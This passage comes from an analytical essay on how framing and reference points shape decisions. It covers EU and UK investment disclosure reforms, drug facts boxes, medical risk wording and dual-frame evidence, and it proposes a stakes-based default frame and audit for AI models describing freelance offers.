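The early scenarios could be far too optimistic, because manufacturers had to calculate them from recent returns and markets had been rising. Deloitte reported that some funds' "moderate" scenarios implied returns of over 100 percent in a single year. The FCA's *Statement on communications in relation to PRIIPs* acknowledged that, for a minority of products, the required figures could mislead consumers. The European Supervisory Authorities (2019), the EU's three financial regulators, recommended that manufacturers add a warning about the limits of the figures.

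The European Commission's *Consumer testing study* reports a later test in which more than 7,500 people in five countries saw one of ten versions of the performance information, covering 11 products. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Draft Final Report following consultation on draft regulatory technical standards* (2020) concludes that participants generally made good investment decisions whichever version of the scenario table they saw. One version that stressed probabilities improved understanding slightly.

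The participants chose well given the numbers in the table, but this is only partly reassuring because the main complaint was that those numbers were wrong. If a table is easy to understand, readers are also more likely to take a bad forecast from it. The regulators recognized this and concluded that the layout might not need much change as long as the figures were appropriate.

The European Commission (2021) therefore changed how the scenarios are calculated so that they would not give an overly positive outlook. For most funds, the unfavorable, moderate and favorable scenarios now show the worst, middle and best results over past holding periods, using at least ten years of data. A short boom now affects the scenarios less, but the investor's expectations still depend on which years the rule selects.

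### Current reform in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the document when it left the EU, but in *PS22/2* (2022) the FCA replaced the numerical scenarios with a description in words. Under *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), the FCA will drop the whole template, partly because most people in its tests did not find the documents engaging. The FCA's *Review of how well pre-sale investment disclosure documents work for consumers* also found the current documents too hard for most people to read and understand.

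Firms will design their own product summaries but must calculate costs, risk and past performance in standard ways. They have been able to use the new summaries since April 2026, and all firms must comply from 8 June 2027.

The past-performance section will show a graph of how the value of a £10,000 investment would have changed over a period of up to ten years, normally beside a benchmark. If a fund grew to £15,000 while its benchmark reached £17,000, the investor can see a gain of £5,000 relative to the starting amount or a shortfall of £2,000 relative to the benchmark. For some products, the manufacturer chooses the benchmark and so has some control over that second reference point.

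The FCA says openly that it hopes the new format will lead more people to invest, and that it doesn't want product information to put them off by overemphasizing risk. A regulator that thought people already took too much risk might start from the same facts and prescribe a different format.

The EU is keeping its template but revising it. Linklaters' briefing *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) describes the agreed changes, including a summary headed "Product at a glance" and permission to show past performance where it is meaningful. Forward-looking scenarios will remain but must use realistic data and plausible assumptions. Legislators discussed letting investors adjust the amount or holding period in the electronic version, but left this out. The European Parliament approved the changes in November 2026, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), and Linklaters expected most of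 them to apply from around 2029.

At the same session, Parliament rejected a companion directive on investor protection that would have ended the duty to notify clients when their portfolio loses 10 percent of its value. Its supporters feared that such notices cause panic selling. The duty remains in force while the Council decides what to do next. The notice frames the change as a loss, and a client who had been comparing her portfolio with its value five years ago may start comparing it with last quarter's.

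### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, physicians at Dartmouth, designed a one-page table for prescription drugs. It shows how many people in a trial had each good or bad outcome with the drug, and how many had it with a placebo or another treatment. The comparison group is therefore the baseline. American drug advertisements already had to list side effects, but Welch said in The Dartmouth's *Profs say fact boxes needed for drug ads* (2009) that they never explained how well the drugs worked.

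The three tested the box in two randomized trials, published in 2009. Adults aged 35 to 70 received advertisements for two drugs, either with the box or with the usual small-print summary, and answered questions by mail. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the heartburn trial had 231 people and the heart disease trial had 219.

Dartmouth Medicine reports that in the heart disease trial, 72 percent of people who saw the box correctly stated how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9 percent of those who did not. Among those without the box, 65 percent overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. In the heartburn trial, one drug worked better than the other and had similar side effects. When asked which they would take if both were free, 68 percent of people with the box picked the better drug, compared with 31 percent of those without it.

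These are by far the largest effects of any format discussed here, but the box was tested under easier conditions than the payment warning. Participants had a clear question to answer and no habits to overcome. The box also gave one group facts that the other didn't have, so the trials show the value of the information more than the value of the layout. Neither trial followed patients to see which drugs they later took.

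Congress asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2010 to consider requiring such boxes, but the agency did not adopt them. FDA reviewers have the data to fill them in, since they spend up to a year examining each drug's trials. Schwartz and Woloshin complained in an article described by Dartmouth Medical School (2009) that much of what the reviewers learn never reaches the label.

### Describing a medicine's risks

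Official advice on medicine risks has moved toward the kind of figures used in the box. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. An advertiser could say that it cuts the risk by 25 percent, but in absolute terms, one person in 100 avoids a heart attack. In an interview with WNIN (2014), Woloshin and Schwartz compare the percentage claim to a sale sign. Half off a pack of gum saves only a few cents, so a patient told of a 50 percent reduction should ask "50 percent of what?"

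In nonbinding 2023 guidance on consumer advertising, the FDA recommends that companies use absolute figures and include them whenever they give relative ones. It also recommends reporting the comparison group's results.

Risks should also share a denominator, because 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000 are easier to compare than 1 in 25 and 1 in 40. Standard European package leaflets instead describe a "common" side effect as one that may affect up to 1 in 10 people, an "uncommon" one as up to 1 in 100 and a "rare" one as up to 1 in 1,000. A side effect that 2 in 100 people experience therefore appears under "up to 1 in 10". The numbers are still better than the words alone. When Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and colleagues tested the verbal labels in the early 2000s, people greatly overestimated the risks.

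In its 2021 guideline on shared decision making, the British health institute NICE tells clinicians to use absolute risks with a constant denominator and to state both outcomes. For the heart drug, that means saying that 3 people in 100 will have a heart attack and 97 will not, compared with 4 and 96 without the drug. Stating both outcomes removes the choice between gain and loss wording. But the drug is still compared with taking nothing, and it might look less impressive beside a cheaper drug.

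### A shorter prospectus, and the case against disclosure

In 2009, American regulators allowed mutual funds to give investors a Summary Prospectus of a few pages instead of the full document, which should help if people ignore disclosures because they are too long. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment in which people received one version or the other and chose a portfolio of stock funds and one of bond funds. The experiment found no evidence that the short version changed their choices.

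The FINRA Foundation's *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals Mutual Fund Choices* reports that participants didn't avoid sales loads, which are fees for buying a fund, even when they were investing for only one month. If they understood the fees, they must have expected their funds to beat the cheapest ones by 24 percentage points a year. More likely, they overlooked the fees or didn't understand them. The simplified disclosure cut the time people took to decide from 31.2 minutes to 22.5 without changing their decisions, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than the regulators hoped for.

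The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that such failures are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they point out that disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, sellers present them properly, and people notice, read, understand and use them. If half the people who reached each of those last four steps completed it, only about 6 percent would use the information. Simplifying one form doesn't solve the problem, because the form competes with every other disclosure a person receives and because many of the decisions themselves are complicated. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that most people want advice rather than data, and that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures because they are cheap and few people object to them.

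Critics, including the law professor Ryan Bubb in 2015, have replied that this evidence comes largely from bad disclosures. Some field results support them. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse printed information on the envelopes in which American payday lenders handed over cash. One short message compared, in dollars, the fees that add up over three months on a typical payday loan with the cost of the same debt on a credit card. Borrowers who received it took out about 11 percent fewer payday loans over the following months.

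In principle, disclosure can also work when few people read it, if it makes sellers behave better. The best-known example is Los Angeles, where restaurants have had to display hygiene grades since 1998. An early study credited the grades with a fall in food poisoning, but in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the data and found no such effect.

On balance, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about long documents and routine statements, but too pessimistic about short comparisons that reach people as they decide. Their remark about advice also raises a problem for AI assistants, because an assistant that reads the documents and gives people the advice they want also chooses the frame.

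### What an assistant can borrow

Two features of these formats would transfer easily to an assistant. The first is a fixed comparator. A marketplace's assistant could be required to show every contract beside the best available fixed fee, much as the drug box shows a drug beside a placebo, so that it could not pick whichever comparison sells best. The second is a common format across sellers. The FCA's experiment suggests that a figure can mislead when only one product carries it, so an assistant that gives a yearly cost for one plan should give one for every plan.

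Developers could also test AI assistants on users, with some changes to the method. The Fed could test a single table and drop a figure that people misunderstood. An assistant's wording varies between conversations, so its developer would have to test many answers and check what users believed and chose afterwards. The European scenarios show that the developer should also check whether the figures are right.

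Even a tested, uniform format would influence the designer's choice. Suppose a regulator required every marketplace to list total payments, so that she saw $1,000 for the fixed fee and $1,150 or $900 for the contract. If she counts from zero, all three amounts are gains. On the 1992 value function, with the probabilities at face value, the contract scores 445.8 and the fixed fee 436.5, so she would sign the contract. If the required table showed differences from the fixed fee instead, she would see a gain of $150 or a loss of $100, and she would refuse. Both tables are accurate and easy to read. A designer who always counts from the fixed fee would refuse with either table, but for others the regulator would be choosing the reference point, as the marketplace does now. The regulator at least earns no commission, and people can debate its decision in public.

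A conversation can have an advantage over a printed page because it is personal. An assistant can replace the €10,000 in the European document with the amount a user has, and the British rules allow sellers to do something similar in the past-performance graph. But if each assistant also chooses its own holding period and assumptions, users can no longer compare one seller's figures with another's. Standardizing the calculation and letting users choose the inputs would avoid most of this problem.

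An assistant can also keep talking after it shows the table. It could give the designer the required figures and then remark that by taking the fixed fee she would be giving up the chance of $1,150. Under the new British rules, distributors may not alter the manufacturer's summary, but they have considerable freedom in how they lead a customer to it. A similar rule for assistants would guarantee that users see one stable description, but it would leave most of the conversation unregulated. None of the trials described here tested a standard table alongside an adviser who was free to talk about it, so they can't show how much of the table's effect would remain in that setting.

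## Which frame should an assistant use by default?

No regulator prescribes a table for freelance offers, so an assistant's developer has to decide how to describe them. The default frame is the description the assistant uses when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. A good default helps the designer understand her options and gives the operator little room to favor whatever earns it more, though none of the candidates does both perfectly.

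### Eight candidates

The table applies each candidate to the fee example. A real assistant would also mention the equal odds every time.

| Default | What the assistant would say | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | "You end up with $1,000 from the fixed fee, and with $1,150 or $900 from the contract." | The payments and the odds |
| Present position | "You have no other work this week. The fee would add $1,000, and the contract $1,150 or $900." | What she already has |
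| Her own baseline | "You need $950 for rent. The fee leaves $50 over. The contract leaves $200 over or $50 short." | Her goal and where it came from |
| Realistic expectation | "Jobs like this usually pay you about $1,020. The fee is $20 below that, and the contract would be $130 above it or $120 below." | Reliable data on similar jobs |
| Dual frame | "Compared with the fee, the contract pays $150 more or $100 less. Compared with the contract, the fee pays $150 less or $100 more." | The payments and the odds |
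| Endorsed frame | "You've now seen the offer compared with the fee, the top payment and your rent. Which comparison should I use?" | Her opinion after seeing several frames |
| Two choices | "You refused when I counted from the fee and signed when I counted from $1,150. What changed?" | Her answers under both frames |
| Later satisfaction | "Designers like you were happiest later if they had counted from $900. The fee is $100 above that, and the contract $250 above it or level with it." | How satisfied similar people were under each frame |

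### Defaults that use one baseline

Listing final outcomes is close to what expected utility theory recommends, and it gives an operator no baseline to exploit. But the designer may supply her own baseline. As with the standard tables for payments, she signs the contract if she counts from zero and refuses if she counts from the fee. A stricter version would add her savings to each outcome. With $8,000 in the bank, she would have $9,000 after taking the fee, and $9,150 or $8,900 after the contract. Those totals make the difference between the options look small, which may be misleading if she can't touch her savings, and the assistant would need to know her bank balance.

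Leland, Schneider and Wilcox try to settle the layout question formally. They define a "transparent frame" for choices that involve risk or time, prove that each choice has only one, and show how to construct it. An experiment confirmed most of their predictions about how people's choices under risk change between this frame and ordinary formats. A unique layout would leave an operator less to decide, but people may not choose better with it, and they may still bring their own reference points.

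If an assistant starts from the user's present position, she can check the facts. Starting there also fits the finding by Baillon and colleagues that the status quo is one of the two most common reference points. But the description changes with her situation. Once she has accepted the fixed fee, the same contract becomes a chance of $150 more and a risk of $100 less, which she refuses. Always measuring from what people have will tend to keep them where they are, even when they asked for advice because they wanted a change.

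A baseline the user names can reflect something that matters to her. If the designer measures outcomes from her $950 rent, the fee scores 31.3 on the 1992 value function and the contract 17.8, so she takes the fee. Her loss aversion is easy to defend in this case, because being $50 short on the rent may cause trouble that having $50 less in savings would not. This is the best reason to use any single baseline. Relying on the user's baseline fails when she has no goal in mind, when her goal is out of date, or when somebody else led her to adopt it.

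A realistic expectation gives her some information about the market and may match how she will feel when the money arrives. However, any error in the estimate becomes an error in the frame. If similar jobs really pay $980, the fee is a $20 gain, not a $20 shortfall. Operators also have reasons to skew forecasts up or down, so this default requires the most trust in whoever supplies the data.

### What happens when people see both frames

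Giving both frames seems the obvious way to avoid taking sides, and most of the evidence on it comes from medicine. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about the chance of living than when they read about the chance of dying. Among physicians, 84 percent chose surgery after reading that 90 percent of patients survive the first month, compared with 50 percent after reading that 10 percent die, according to *Puzzle surgery or radiation*. No group read both frames, so the experiment didn't test the effect of giving both.

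In *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985) asked 208 visitors to a cancer institute and 216 nursing students to choose between drug treatments described by the chance of surviving, the chance of dying, or both. The framing effect came mainly from whether the word "survive" appeared. If so, a dual frame, which gives both chances, should work much like a survival frame, since it also contains the word.

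Several later studies found this pattern. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review by van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), includes a 1989 experiment in which people weighed a more effective treatment against a less toxic one. Those who saw only the chance of dying found the more effective treatment less desirable than those who saw the chance of surviving or both figures did. *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, by Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), found that people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than people who saw survival curves or both.

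Peng, He and colleagues (2013) report in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* how far answers under the dual frame were from answers under each single frame. They analyzed answers from 404 Chinese medical students on a scale from 1 (certain to pick radiation) to 6 (certain to pick surgery). In the scenario, half of the surgery patients died during the operation, but more were alive five years later than after radiation.

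| Task | Survival frame | Both | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |

When the students gave advice, their responses to the dual frame fell about 70 percent of the way from those under the mortality frame to those under the survival frame. The difference between the dual and survival frames was not statistically significant. When the students chose for themselves, the frames made no significant difference.

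When people see both survival and mortality figures, they may choose as if they had seen only one of them, and the amount of detail can determine which one. Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave people both kinds of figures for lung cancer treatments. With figures for one month, one year and five years, patients preferred the treatment that people usually choose when they see only mortality figures. With figures for six points in time, patients and physicians preferred the treatment that people usually choose when they see only survival figures.

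In the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when Druckman completed the sure option, which suggested that a full description was enough to remove it. The experiment with 81 variants still found an effect, but only 97 people in it had read complete descriptions. DeKay (2026) repeated that experiment in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* with 1,697 people who resembled the US population. The effect persisted among the 477 who read complete descriptions. DeKay and Dou (2024) reported in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* that the effect with complete descriptions was half as large as the standard effect, or about 13 points if the usual gap is 26.

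DeKay and Dou's study is now the best evidence on completing a description, and it makes Druckman's result look too optimistic. The complete gain version is still worded in terms of how many people will be saved and how many will not, so giving all the numbers does not remove the gain frame. DeKay and Dou could not explain the framing effect that remained.

### When two frames cancel

The fee example shows what would have to happen for a dual frame to cancel loss aversion. Let a be the value of gaining $150 (82.2) and b the value of gaining $100 (57.5). If the designer counts from the fee, the contract scores ½(a − λb). If she counts from the contract, swapping it for the fee scores ½(b − λa). Suppose she gives the two comparisons equal weight. The contract's average advantage is then

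½ · [½(a − λb) − ½(b − λa)] = ¼(1 + λ)(a − b)

Because a is larger than b, the result is positive for any λ, and she signs. Loss aversion makes her equally reluctant to give up the fee in one comparison and the contract in the other, so it no longer affects which option she prefers.

The cancellation depends on her giving both comparisons enough weight. With λ = 2.25, she refuses if the comparison that starts from the fee gets more than about 73 percent of the weight. The medical studies suggest that attention is often this lopsided. One version may dominate because it comes first, contains a striking word, or matches a baseline the reader already has.

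The two comparisons also have to mirror each other. If an assistant instead used the fee and the guaranteed $900 as its two baselines, the contract would be 6.9 points better than the fee counted from $900 and 23.6 points worse counted from $1,000, so with equal weights she would refuse the contract. An operator who can choose the baselines can therefore still influence her decision. Even a perfectly balanced dual frame is not neutral, because it leads her to choose as if she had no loss aversion. Someone who thinks felt losses matter could object to that.

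### Other ways to reduce framing effects

*Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (I.M. Matters, 2011) describes a study in which people judged a treatment most favorably when they read its relative reduction in deaths and least favorably when they read absolute survival rates. Doctors were as susceptible to this effect as patients. People made the most accurate decisions when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together.

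Showing several formats together can confuse people, according to the review by van de Water and colleagues. In a 2003 experiment, people who read the benefit of chemotherapy as a relative reduction were more likely to choose it than people who read it in one of three other formats. After everyone had seen all four formats, the groups' choices no longer differed significantly, but people found the four together more confusing than one alone. Other studies in the review found that people understood graphs better when they had less to take in at once. In one, people who saw two pairs of graphs in sequence answered more accurately than people who saw all four graphs together.

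Training users could also reduce framing effects. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several kinds of framing effect among medical students and residents in Argentina. Attribute framing was among the hardest to reduce, which is discouraging because assistants often describe a single option by its success or failure rate. Few users will take a statistics course before asking an assistant for advice.

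The problem may also be smaller in practice than in these experiments. The review *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference* found that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery under a survival frame as under a mortality frame. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions. There is even less evidence on dual frames in practice. The review *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* found a recommendation to present good and bad outcomes in balance, and two decision aids that did so. It found no report of how this affected patients.

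### Asking the user to reconsider

An assistant can also let the user settle the conflict between frames. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) tested this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical retirement investments. They saw the same investments in several formats, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the stages combined. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed them side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could keep both answers, change one or swap them.

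The main results come from 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0 percent of conflicting pairs so that the answers agreed. When shown pairs that already agreed, they changed only 1.9 percent, so the question alone did not make them change their answers. Over the two sessions, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of the possible cases.

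It is less clear that the students uncovered preferences they already had. In 45.7 percent of their explanations for a revision, they said they had made a mistake at first, but in 38.4 percent they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second explanation fits a constructed preference. Agreement between the two sessions was also only modestly higher for final answers than for first answers. Among students who saw the same amounts both times, 77.7 percent of final answers matched, compared with 72.5 percent of first answers.

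One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes chose differently between two later investments depending on whether they had earlier passed up a safe one, at a rate of 13.9 percent at the start and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the forgone safe payment may have acted as a reference point, although the students' choices did not shift in the direction their model predicted. The designer would also have to pass up a safe payment, her fixed fee, so showing her the conflict may not resolve it.

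People don't always need to resolve a conflict between the choices they make under different frames. Of the reasons students gave for leaving a conflict in place, 56.8 percent were that the situations were different enough and 24.9 percent were that some options were equally good. Other people's opinions can also be a reason. In three experiments with 1,954 people, *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing* found that observers thought less of people who played safe when the outcomes were losses, and less of people who took risks when the outcomes were gains. Someone who has to justify a decision to a boss may sensibly adapt to the frame the boss will use.

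An assistant also needs to know when a reversal is a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting choices people could improve, using more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. Misunderstanding the options was a strong sign of a bad choice, but checking for it missed many bad choices. Low confidence was a poor signal, since people often felt unsure only because the outcome was uncertain or the options were nearly equal. So the assistant should check that the designer knows what each option pays, but it shouldn't treat hesitation as proof that she is wrong.

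Picking the frame she endorses is less work for a user than making two choices, and she could set it once and change it later. But people may endorse the frame that comforts them. In one small study in van de Water and colleagues' review, 25 of 26 participants preferred positive framing and one preferred a mixed frame. In another, 43 percent preferred positively framed risks, 33 percent preferred negatively framed ones, and the rest had no preference. A user's choice also depends on which frames the assistant offers and in what order. The setting is still good to offer, but the frames users pick are a weak justification for the default.

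### Choosing the frame by later satisfaction

An assistant could use whichever frame leaves people happiest with the result. This approach appeals to anyone who cares more about outcomes than procedure. Reck and Seibold's analysis gives it some support, because a low reference point can make people better off whether or not felt losses count toward their welfare.

A low baseline, like a low forecast, makes almost any result satisfying, so a system that maximized satisfaction would keep lowering the baseline as long as users believed it. It would also learn from luck, because a designer's satisfaction with the contract depends partly on which payment she happens to get. Satisfaction data can show that a default leads to regret, but they shouldn't be used to choose the default.

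### Objections to any default

Every default, including all eight candidates, favors some reference point. Totals favor zero or whatever number the user has in mind, and a dual frame favors its two baselines. Defaults still differ in whether the developer publishes the rule, applies it regardless of commission, and lets users change it. Taking these steps doesn't make the frame neutral, but it prevents the operator from picking a baseline for each sale.

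**More frames mean more to read.** The confusion in the chemotherapy experiment shows that this is a real burden, which is a reason to add the extra frame only for choices that might depend on it. The dual frame in the table adds 24 words, which is little to read when a month's income is at stake but too much for a $3 app.

**The user's baseline may come from an advertisement.** Suppose a marketplace advertises that "top designers earn $1,150", and a designer then tells the assistant that $1,150 is her target. If the assistant uses that number as the reference point, it presents the marketplace's frame as hers. It can ask what the money is for. If she needs it for rent, she has a reason to care about the figure that doesn't depend on the advertisement. If she still wants to use $1,150, the assistant should respect that and add one comparison that doesn't come from the marketplace.

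**A uniform default standardizes people's choices.** In the earlier example, 30 percent of freelancers signed when the description counted from $1,000 and 60 percent when it counted from $1,150. If a million freelancers had such offers and every assistant used the same baseline, the developer's choice of baseline would change 300,000 decisions in the same direction. Assigning the two baselines at random would produce about 450,000 signatures, but the wording would influence each person as much as before, and the same user might get different descriptions on different days. Basing them on users' own circumstances is a better way to vary them because there are reasons for the differences.

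### A default that depends on the stakes

The following rule combines the evidence and arguments above, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. Under this rule, an assistant starts every description with final outcomes, because describing them takes the least information and users can check them. It then adds other frames according to how much the user could lose, relative to her means, and how easily she could undo the choice.

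| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Final outcomes only (a monthly streaming plan) | Final outcomes and a dual frame (a nonrefundable ticket) |
| **High stakes** | Final outcomes, a dual frame and the user's own baseline, with a later review (a monthly savings rate) | All of these, plus a choice under two frames before she commits (major surgery) |

The assistant can show only totals when the extra frames would make no difference, such as when one option pays more in every case. For closer offers, it could calculate whether the choice would change with the baseline. The designer's choice would change if the contract's top payment were between about $1,083 and $1,251. That range assumes a typical λ, so the assistant should treat it as a reason to show more frames, not as a prediction of her choice.

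The designer's offer is in the range, and she can't undo the contract once she signs. If $100 matters little to her, the assistant might write:

"The fixed fee pays $1,000. The contract pays either $1,150 or $900, with equal probability. The contract would pay $150 more or $100 less than the fee, which means the fee would pay $150 less or $100 more than the contract. Is there a bill this month that $900 wouldn't cover?"

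If she mentions her $950 rent, the assistant adds a comparison with the rent. If she could lose her apartment by missing the rent, the stakes are high enough that the assistant should ask, before she signs, which option she would take under each comparison. If her answers conflict, it can check that she understands the payments and ask which consideration matters more this month. It should let her leave her preference unresolved or take another day, rather than declare one answer the real one.

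Realistic expectations and later satisfaction have a smaller role in this rule. The assistant can give a realistic expectation as a forecast, with its source and a range, when the user needs one to plan. The developer can use later satisfaction to look for problems. Neither should automatically determine the baseline, because both reward people for setting expectations at a level that suits them.

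An operator could abuse this rule by classifying profitable choices as low stakes so that users see only one frame. The thresholds therefore have to be public, and an auditor has to test how the assistant applies them.

### How to audit the default

An audit has to measure whether frames change users' choices and whether revenue changes the assistant's frames. A workable design has six steps.

1. **Fix the facts.** The auditor writes a set of offers with identical payments and odds in every version. Some should be close calls like the designer's, and some should have one option that is clearly better. A large gap on a clear case would suggest that people are misreading the text.

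2. **Swap the frame and the order separately.** Imperatrice and colleagues show why the order matters. In the classic problem's loss frame, the model Jev never chose the risky option when the certain one came first, but it did so in 15 of 250 runs when the risky one came first. An audit with only one order would have mixed up the two effects. The neutral version needs care too. Zhang and colleagues used templates that an auditor could adapt, but their neutral template states only the probability of a positive outcome, which makes it close to a gain frame.

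3. **Measure the framing gap in people.** The auditor randomly assigns consenting users to the versions and records what they choose. If choices are about evenly split, roughly 390 people per version give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. A 5-point gap requires about 1,570. Participants should also state what each option pays, so that the auditor can separate misunderstanding from a change of preference. Real offers give better evidence than hypothetical ones, but for high stakes the auditor should use hypothetical choices or compensate people for any loss.

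4. **Put a price on the gap.** *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) does this for AI systems that shop on people's behalf. Telling GPT-4o that 9 in 10 buyers keep a product, instead of that 1 in 10 return it, had the same effect on its choice as a price difference of 22.3 percent. Rewriting a rating of 4.8 out of 5 as 9.6 out of 10 had no effect. An auditor could vary payments in the same way for human users. On the simple calculation, the designer signs at a top payment of $1,083 if she counts from that payment, but only at $1,251 if she counts from the fee. The change of baseline is worth $168 on the top payment, or $84 in average pay.

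5. **Vary the operator's revenue.** The auditor runs the earlier test that switches the higher commission between contracts and fixed fees, and records the order of the options and any second frame as well as the baseline. To catch a slant fixed in training, the auditor should also check real conversations for a link between the operator's margin on an option and how favorably the assistant frames it. Such a link alone doesn't prove a bad motive, since profitable options may differ in other ways, but the operator should have to explain it.

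6. **Combine the two measurements.** Suppose the commission raises the use of the $1,150 baseline from 30 to 70 percent of descriptions, and that baseline raises the share of people who sign by 30 points. Then the commission changes the choices of about 0.40 × 0.30 = 12 percent of users. This assumes that the baseline has the same effect in the conversations where the commission changed it as in the experiment.

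The combined figure matters because either measurement alone can mislead. An assistant may have a large framing gap on close calls but choose its frames without regard to revenue. Another may consistently word offers to favor those with higher commissions, but users may ignore the wording. The auditor should also repeat the test after each major update, since a new model may describe the same offer differently even if the developer's written rule hasn't changed.
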